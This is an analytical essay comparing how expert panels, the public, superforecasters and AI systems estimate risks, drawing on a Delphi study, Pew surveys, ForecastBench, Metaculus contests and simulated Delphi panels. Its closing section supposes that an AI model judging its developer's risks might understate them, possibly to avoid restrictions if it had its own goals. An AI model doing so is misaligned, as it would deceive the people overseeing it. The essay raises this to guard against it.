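Governments and companies have to decide which risks to address first, so they need to compare harms as different as a cyberattack and a loss of privacy. Separate estimates of how often attacks succeed or models improve aren't enough for that. A severity rating combines a forecast with a judgement about what matters. Researchers can later check the forecast against events, but not a judgement about how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

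### Who rated which risks

To join the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or think tank, or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Of the 272 participants, 84% met both conditions. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people who were in their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other participants came through an open application form and professional networks. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

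Each expert rated severity only for the risks on which they claimed expertise, which spared them from guessing about unfamiliar subjects. But someone who chooses to study a risk probably takes it more seriously than most people do. One risk may also have a higher rating than another only because different experts rated it. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency.

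The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study's main text doesn't give results for each round, so it doesn't show how much the feedback between rounds changed the ratings. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Even if the ratings barely changed, that would be weak evidence that people had reconsidered them and still agreed with them.

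### Severity under two scenarios

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this first for "business as usual", with no new safeguards specific to AI, and then for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

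| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
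| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The order of these five risks means very little, because their mean ratings differ by at most 0.05 points and the intervals for catastrophe overlap. The list is more useful as a rough group of risks the panel considered serious.

Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by about half a point or slightly less and changed the priorities. The chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell to 7%, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), neither of which was in the original top five. An official with a limited budget needs to know how much a safeguard would achieve, so the size of the fall may be more useful than the starting level.

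However, Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks with the highest starting levels also had the most room to fall. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for this. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 58% for competition and 44% for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that experts thought competition easier to control. The comparison is only suggestive, because different groups of experts rated the two risks and the scenario didn't specify any policies. One expert may have imagined a treaty and another a voluntary code. The researchers also didn't ask what the safeguards would cost.

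Every expert could choose up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of experts chose that risk, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity. Experts may have worried about harms that the severity scale doesn't measure well, or about risks they knew less about.

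### How the scale affects the answers

Averaging the five levels treats each step up as an equal increase in harm, but the steps differ greatly in the number of deaths. Level 3 means 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 up to a million and level 5 more than a million. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has equal chances of level 1 and level 5. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first kills fewer than 100 people and the second kills more than 500,000 on average. The probability of level 5 is therefore more informative than the mean for decisions about catastrophe.

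That probability also depends on the format. An expert with no idea how bad a risk might be could reasonably put 20 points on each level, giving catastrophe a 20% chance. The panel's highest figures are close to this. Experts who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would have had to enter a hundredth of a point or round down to zero. We can't tell how much this raised the estimates, but it is a reason not to treat the finding that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations, as 24 separate warnings.

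The averages also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes, especially for risks without historical records, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals.

Readers also can't add the risks together. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for a single risk. The panel didn't estimate this combined chance, and the categories overlap. Using AI to help make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

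These figures are far higher than those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly because the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, while a loss of $100 billion was enough here. If experts added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year would qualify. The organisers raised the threshold from $10 billion after testers pointed out that it was too low. Some AI risks may already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

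### Where experts and the public differ

The Delphi panel had no lay members, so it can't show whether the public would choose the same priorities. Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions are better for this. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two such surveys, which the Pew Research Center ran in the second half of 2024. For the public survey, Pew recruited 5,410 adults by randomly sampling addresses and weighted their answers to match the population. For the expert survey, it recruited 1,013 AI experts living in the United States from among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so those answers represent only the experts who replied.

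| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
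| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and experts disagree most about AI's benefits. They agree closely on several harms, and about six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A survey that asked only whether people feel positive about AI would therefore exaggerate how much the two groups disagree about policy.

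The public and the experts probably differ in their concern about jobs partly because their forecasts differ. The public is 25 percentage points more likely than the experts to expect fewer jobs, and 31 points more likely to be highly concerned about job losses. If both groups made the same forecast, the gap in concern might shrink a good deal. Employment figures will eventually show whose forecasts were more accurate, including for truck drivers, where the experts are more pessimistic than the public.

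In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would be good for the United States was 16 percentage points higher than the share of the public. The gap was 39 points in Pew's earlier surveys. The surveys differed in wording and participants, so the smaller gap doesn't show that opinions have converged.

The make-up of an expert panel affects its answers too. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the total would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Experts at universities were also more likely than those at private companies to have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (60% compared with 39%).

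### An older debate about expert and lay judgement

Researchers argued about such differences long before they studied AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed that experts judge a risk mainly by the deaths it is likely to cause, whereas lay people also consider how much they dread it, whether they can control their exposure, and whether the harm is fairly distributed. If so, a person who fears nuclear power more than driving may be right about the number of deaths but mean something broader by "risk".

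Pew's results are consistent with this account but don't test it. People who expect to lose their jobs while others profit have reason to find AI unfair, and 43% of the public expected AI to harm them personally, compared with 15% of the experts. But this gap could also arise because the two groups forecast AI's effects differently, or because experts have a personal stake in AI.

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined nine studies and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts and lay people also differed in social background, which is linked to how people judge risk.

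Pew's figures allow a partial check on that last objection. The expert group probably had a higher share of men than the public, and men are more positive about AI in both groups. But 36% of female experts were positive about AI's effect on the country, compared with 22% of men in the public, so sex can't account for most of the gap. Education, income or a career in AI might still account for most of it.

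The evidence on accuracy was even thinner. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had compared both groups' estimates with actual death rates. The experts came closer, but only 15 took part, from a mixture of fields. Rowe and Wright's criticism therefore shows that experts' superiority was unproven, not that it was false. The tournament has since provided much stronger evidence that an untrained public forecasts less accurately than specialists, at least on questions with short-term answers. It has no bearing on whether the public is wrong to care about control or fairness.

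### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

A more basic problem with lay estimates of very rare events is that they can change greatly with the response format. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure fell between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its domain experts, so a cheap survey seemed able to reproduce the judgement of people who had studied the question for months.

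The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten reference events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now completed the phrase "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Percentage format | "1 in X" with reference events | Reduction |
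|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Nothing about AI could explain such a change. The institute changed the format and added the reference events at the same time, so we can't tell from the test which mattered more. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) with the institute's research director, describes a follow-up that removed the least likely reference events. Several respondents chose the lowest probability they were shown. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely" and used whichever number seemed to express it.

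People do the same with percentages. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She called herself an optimist and said about 15%. Survey instructions often don't help. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that everything below 50% meant "more likely not to occur than to occur", which applies equally to 40% and to 0.001%.

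*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports a format effect in the same direction: "1 in 20" generally seems riskier to people than "5%". Someone who wants to express a certain level of worry may therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" form. But the effect is modest, so the reference events and people's unfamiliarity with tiny probabilities probably explain more of the 600,000-fold fall.

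#### Is the lower figure better?

Reference events can improve an estimate. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Her estimate rose, so reference events don't always lower estimates. But this is one person's answer, and she could compare stings with lightning. Nobody can confidently make a similar comparison for extinction caused by AI.

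Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk is valid only if the argument behind it is sound, which is also a reason to distrust very small probabilities. Suppose someone's reasoning implies a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction from AI, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk is actually 1%. The possibility of error alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 300 times the original estimate. To defend 1 in 30 million, a person would have to be almost certain that they had overlooked nothing important.

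Neither lay figure is therefore a good estimate of the danger. A percentage from a public survey is better evidence of how people respond to that question than of a probability for a risk model. Comparisons between groups or years are safer if the format stays the same, but opinions may still be unstable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion. Those who had known least about the subject changed their answers most.

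Organisers can test formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from stings or lightning, and use whichever gives the most accurate answers. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people showed that some formats did better than others. A format that works for lightning deaths may still fail for extinction, which has no past frequency to recall.

#### Do specialists show the same effect?

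At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or domain experts. Both groups would probably change their answers less than the public did, because many domain experts had already settled on an estimate and superforecasters have practice with probabilities.

Even if specialists' estimates moved only half as far as the public's on a logarithmic scale, they would fall by a factor of about 775, and the domain experts' 3% would become roughly 1 in 26,000. Forecasters also seem to use very small numbers loosely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that some participants in the tournament, mostly superforecasters, put the risk of extinction at exactly zero. They can't have meant this literally, because then no evidence could ever change their minds. Until someone runs the test, it is safer to treat a specialist's 3% as a sign of serious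 concern than to use it to calculate an expected loss.

### Separating facts from values

A severity rating becomes easier to check if organisers ask about its parts separately. A simple way to combine them is:

severity = the sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how bad it would be)

The probabilities are factual, even when nobody can measure them well, but how bad each outcome would be depends on values. Suppose one risk has a 2% chance of killing a million people, and another has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion loss without any deaths. The second is five times as likely, so the first should rank higher only if a million deaths are more than five times as bad as the financial loss. People who agree on both probabilities can still rank the risks differently because they disagree about that comparison.

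The Delphi study made such choices when it defined its scale. At the lower limits of level 5, a million deaths count the same as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per life. At level 3, one death counts the same as $1 million. This kind of inconsistency is hard to avoid when a single scale covers such different harms, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. But neither the experts nor the organisers had any special authority to decide how much money a life is worth.

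The choice of harms to include also depends on values. None of the ten types of harm on the scale directly covered suffering by AI systems or animals. Experts who rated the welfare of AI systems had to adapt the human rights column, and several said their answers reflected confusion about the question. The low rating for this risk is therefore weak evidence about whether it matters.

Specialists and forecasters are the right people to estimate probabilities, provided that organisers check their track records where they can. The public has a stronger claim to say how bad each outcome would be, since its members would bear most of the harm. The Delphi panel rated AI users and other people affected by AI as most vulnerable to nearly every risk. In a representative survey, members of the public could compare outcomes directly, such as a given number of deaths against a lasting loss of privacy.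 Analysts could then combine these answers with experts' probabilities and show how priorities change under different values.

This division is imperfect because lay people also know relevant facts, such as how their own workplace uses AI, and their comparisons may change once they understand what an outcome involves. Averaging the public's values can also obscure a serious harm to a small group, so the people most exposed to a risk may need to be consulted separately.

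Questions about responsibility depend even more on values. The Delphi panel gave most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, but individual experts gave conflicting arguments. One argued that blaming developers for misuse would be like making knife manufacturers sell blunt knives. Another compared developers to social media platforms, which are better placed than users to stop false information from spreading. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle many disagreements about who is vulnerable, but not about who is responsible. Expert ratings can inform decisions about responsibility, but legislatures and courts have the authority to make them.

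## ForecastBench and Metaculus: public, professional and machine forecasters

Machines can estimate probabilities, though judgements of how bad an outcome would be have to come from people. Since 2024 researchers have scored language models on the same forecasting questions as superforecasters and the public, and some have begun to replace specialist panels with simulated experts. The best AI systems now do about as well as professional forecasters on short-term questions about public events. It is much harder to check whether simulated experts can estimate the quantities in a risk model.

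### The same 200 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs *ForecastBench*, which gives language models 1,000 questions every two weeks. All the questions concern future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people already trade or forecast. Software generates the dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month, from regularly updated statistics.

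In 2024 the researchers also gave a set of 200 questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public, whom they recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Members of the public had an hour to answer 20 questions each. The superforecasters also started with 20 questions each but had nine days. Halfway through, they could read each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer more questions. On average, 49 members of the public and eight superforecasters answered each question, and the researchers scored each group's median.

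The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for forecasts up to 180 days ahead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of 17 models.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

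The public's median was as accurate as the best model of the time. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and the public's median improved on that by about 84% as much as the superforecasters did. The public did very badly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but that result was for typical individuals, while the median here combines 49 answers, which removes many individual errors. The questions also differed, and some people may have looked up the current odds for the market questions.

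The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the public, whose median forecast beat theirs on only 22% of questions. The superforecasters also had more time and could discuss their answers, so the difference reflects both skill and effort.

### The claim of parity

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander argued that AI systems could now beat the best human forecasters, partly because start-ups had told him about large trading profits. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with a more cautious claim, based on its leaderboard, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

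The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final answer. The institute compared this system with the superforecasters' median and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

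The data behind such results are too noisy to separate the systems from the superforecasters, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. The institute says that the margins of error overlap a great deal and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers the market result more significant, because looking up figures and base rates helps with dataset questions, while market questions often require judgement about unusual events.

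### Old human scores and borrowed market prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound.

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the human scores date from 2024. Today's AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on them. The institute had listed this among its caveats, acknowledged that the estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that another single round would go out of date in the same way. It would prefer a continuous competition in which forecasters answer questions from real decision-makers and can update their answers.

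Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, which is only partly true because they had a group stage. But they had little chance to update their forecasts in nine days, compared with about three months on a typical question in the IARPA tournament.

The leaderboard compares one AI system with the median of about eight superforecasters, which is harder to match than a typical superforecaster. Parity with the median is therefore stronger evidence that the system can match an individual superforecaster. But Cassi's system combines several models, so neither side is a single forecaster. Its score is also probably partly due to luck, because it is the best of many entries.

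While a market question is still open, *ForecastBench* scores forecasts against the platform's latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome. A system that copies the crowd can therefore score better than one with a more accurate forecast until the question resolves. Suppose the crowd forecasts 30%, one system copies that figure, and another forecasts 60%. While the question is open, the copier has a perfect score of 0 and the other system scores 0.09. If the event then happens, their scores become 0.49 and 0.16.

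The institute argues in its defence that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. This argument is reasonable for questions about to close but weaker for distant ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, written before the July results, pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and that these were mostly short-term or based on datasets.

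Some systems may be copying the market price, which they receive along with the question. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and objects that nobody has examined how much the leading systems depend on such prices. A system that mostly repeats the market may be accurate, but it won't help with a question that has no market, such as how much a language model would increase criminals' success rate.

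Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times experiment on American interest rates, in which an AI system did no better or worse than the market and relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 rate cut, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI system's fell below 90%. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because it was only one event and a 92% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.0064, hardly worse than a perfect 0.

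### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids two of these problems by asking professionals and AI bots the same new questions and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, which compared them on 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. Most answers were known within a few months.

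For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The table gives the average score of a team of the best bots in each contest, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The table also converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome the professionals put at 70%.

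| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

In summer 2026 the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be somewhat better. The bots' large improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance.

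Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots made the team worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, equivalent to forecasting 62% where the professionals forecast 70%. The ten best bots did better than any team of 30 or more. Metaculus picks its best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the ten weren't chosen for lucky answers on the questions in the comparison. The median of all 274 bots reflects the typical bot, so it keeps the errors that typical bots share.

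Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

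Trading profits are less informative than these contests. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the trader had been chosen beforehand, but it is more plausible for one who became known because of the profit.

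### Where open crowds are biased

Market prices can be biased in some subjects, which matters when they are used as estimates or to score other forecasts. In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of 1,014,122 forecasts on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over a decade. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, the crowds were very well calibrated on average, but they overestimated probabilities in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections.

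*The knowability of the future*, a preprint that appears to describe the same study, reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated when little information was available, which is encouraging for anyone who needs an early estimate. But good calibration across many forecasts doesn't make any one of them certain, as EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) points out.

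The overall result is also weak evidence about technology. Michael Gilead, who led the research at Tel Aviv University, told the Israeli financial newspaper Globes that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics (*החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*). Suppose that technology made up 5% of the questions and crowds overestimated the probabilities on those by ten percentage points. If every other forecast were perfectly calibrated, the average error would be only half a point.

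The finding on technology can be reconciled with the results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, where most forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. A crowd may expect too many products to launch by a given date and still underestimate how quickly test scores will rise. The wording of the question also matters, because optimism about AI raises the forecast for "will a model pass 90% this year?" and lowers it for "will the current record stand?" It would therefore be a mistake to lower every market forecast about AI by a fixed amount.

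The bias could also affect *ForecastBench*. If a crowd overestimates the chance of a technological event, an AI system that makes the same mistake will score well until the question resolves.

### Testing simulated experts

The answers to questions on these platforms eventually become known, but a specialist panel on cyberattacks estimates quantities that may never be observed. Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts for eight of their nine cyber risk models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether such estimates can be trusted.

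Each of their panels had five simulated experts, all running on the same language model but instructed to take different professional backgrounds, such as analysing malware, defending networks or checking compliance with security rules. The experts went through the usual rounds of a Delphi study, with the same model as mediator. A human panel typically takes three or four months, but organisers can repeat a simulated one whenever the evidence changes.

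Lorenz and Fritz couldn't compare estimates of cyber risk with the truth, so they began with hacking benchmarks, where the results are known. They hid the success rate of one AI agent, showed a panel the rates of the others, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The table shows the average error in percentage points for panels running on two commercial models.

| Benchmark | AI agents | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other agents |
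|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The estimates correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers then removed information to see which parts mattered. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guesses near the average of the visible scores would tend to produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Most of the accuracy returned when the panels saw the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmarks alone made little difference.

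The panels therefore relied mainly on what they knew about particular AI models. That knowledge helps predict test scores, but a cyber risk model also requires an estimate of what a score means for criminals. The two groups of human experts in SaferAI's 2025 pilot disagreed about this.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated that pilot with simulated experts. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 16.6 between the two human groups. This shows that simulated experts can produce estimates specialists would find reasonable, though those estimates may still be wrong. If Group B was right to doubt the benchmark, the panel's estimates have the same error as Group A's.

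In a repeat of the later study with nine human experts, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for numbers of attackers or attempts, where the human experts had also disagreed most. A third comparison, on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, had similar results. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave about 65 millimetres, while the human experts gave 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels differed by a factor of 2.6. They diverged most on long-range and open-ended estimates, where an organiser has the least data and most needs advice.

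### Five personas but one model

Five answers from one language model given different job descriptions vary much less than answers from five people. In the repeat of the nine-expert study, first-round answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between simulated experts on the same model, and by 4.8 points when different models simulated the same expert. After feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points, so feedback removed most of the disagreement within each panel but didn't bring the two models much closer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the differences between models or the first-round spread rather than the final spread.

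Using several companies' models helps, but the models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was about the same without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen.

If the models' errors are equally large, average zero and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts would reduce the expected squared error by about 15% compared with using one model, and averaging any number would reduce it by no more than 23%.

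The correlation between the models' errors doesn't show that the models share a bias. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters who both give 70% to an event that doesn't happen make the same error, because both faced the same uncertainty. To find out whether models are unusually alike, researchers would have to compare this correlation with the one between human forecasters' errors on the same questions.

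### Trouble with conditional questions

Risk models consist largely of conditional estimates. *ForecastBench* provides some evidence on a closely related skill, because half of its questions for language models are about pairs of events.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession and a 60% chance that share prices reach a record. Multiplying the two gives a 12% chance of both, which is correct only if the events are unrelated. If a recession would cut the chance of a record to 25%, the chance of both is 5%. To get this right, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a record is if there is a recession.

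On questions about pairs of events, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.076 for superforecasters and 0.096 for the public. The gap of 0.054 between GPT-4o and superforecasters was about twice as large as on single questions. People had forecast each event separately, so the researchers multiplied those forecasts as if the events were unrelated. People would probably have done better still if they had considered how the events were connected. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may have improved.

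Simulated experts running on newer models also misread a conditional quantity. In the ransomware study, they had to estimate the damage when a victim pays. The background material gave a 30% chance of payment and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five members of each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the reasons the models gave. After they clarified the question and ran it again, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

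Two of the nine human experts in SaferAI's pilot also misread a question, but most of the panel understood it, so comparing their answers could reveal the error. Here, most members of both simulated panels made the same mistake, and agreement between two companies' models would have looked like confirmation. The researchers noticed the mistake because they had human answers for comparison. An organiser who uses simulated experts because no human panel is available won't have that check.

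### AI systems as judges of AI risk

An AI company that has to report the risks of its models could ask one of those models for the estimates. Because the company trains the model and writes its instructions, it can influence the answers, deliberately or not. A model trained on text that describes its developer's products as safe might give low estimates without anyone intending it. The problem would be worse if the model had goals of its own, since a low estimate could help it avoid restrictions. The risk assessment should also cover that possibility.

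Lorenz and Fritz did not test for this kind of bias. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates of malware risk than the human groups did, so it did not obviously understate the risk. But the correct estimate is unknown, so a high one can't rule out bias. A model could also answer differently when its own developer's reputation is at stake.

Hiding whose product a rater is judging is a common protection against conflicts of interest, but simulated experts' predictions became useless without the names of the AI agents. Organisers could instead choose a model from a company whose products are not under assessment. Two openly available models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted the benchmark scores about as well as the two commercial ones. Organisers could also use the hidden-score test to check whether a model overrates or underrates its own developer's systems. This would reveal favouritism in predicting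 test scores, but not in judging how much harm follows from them.
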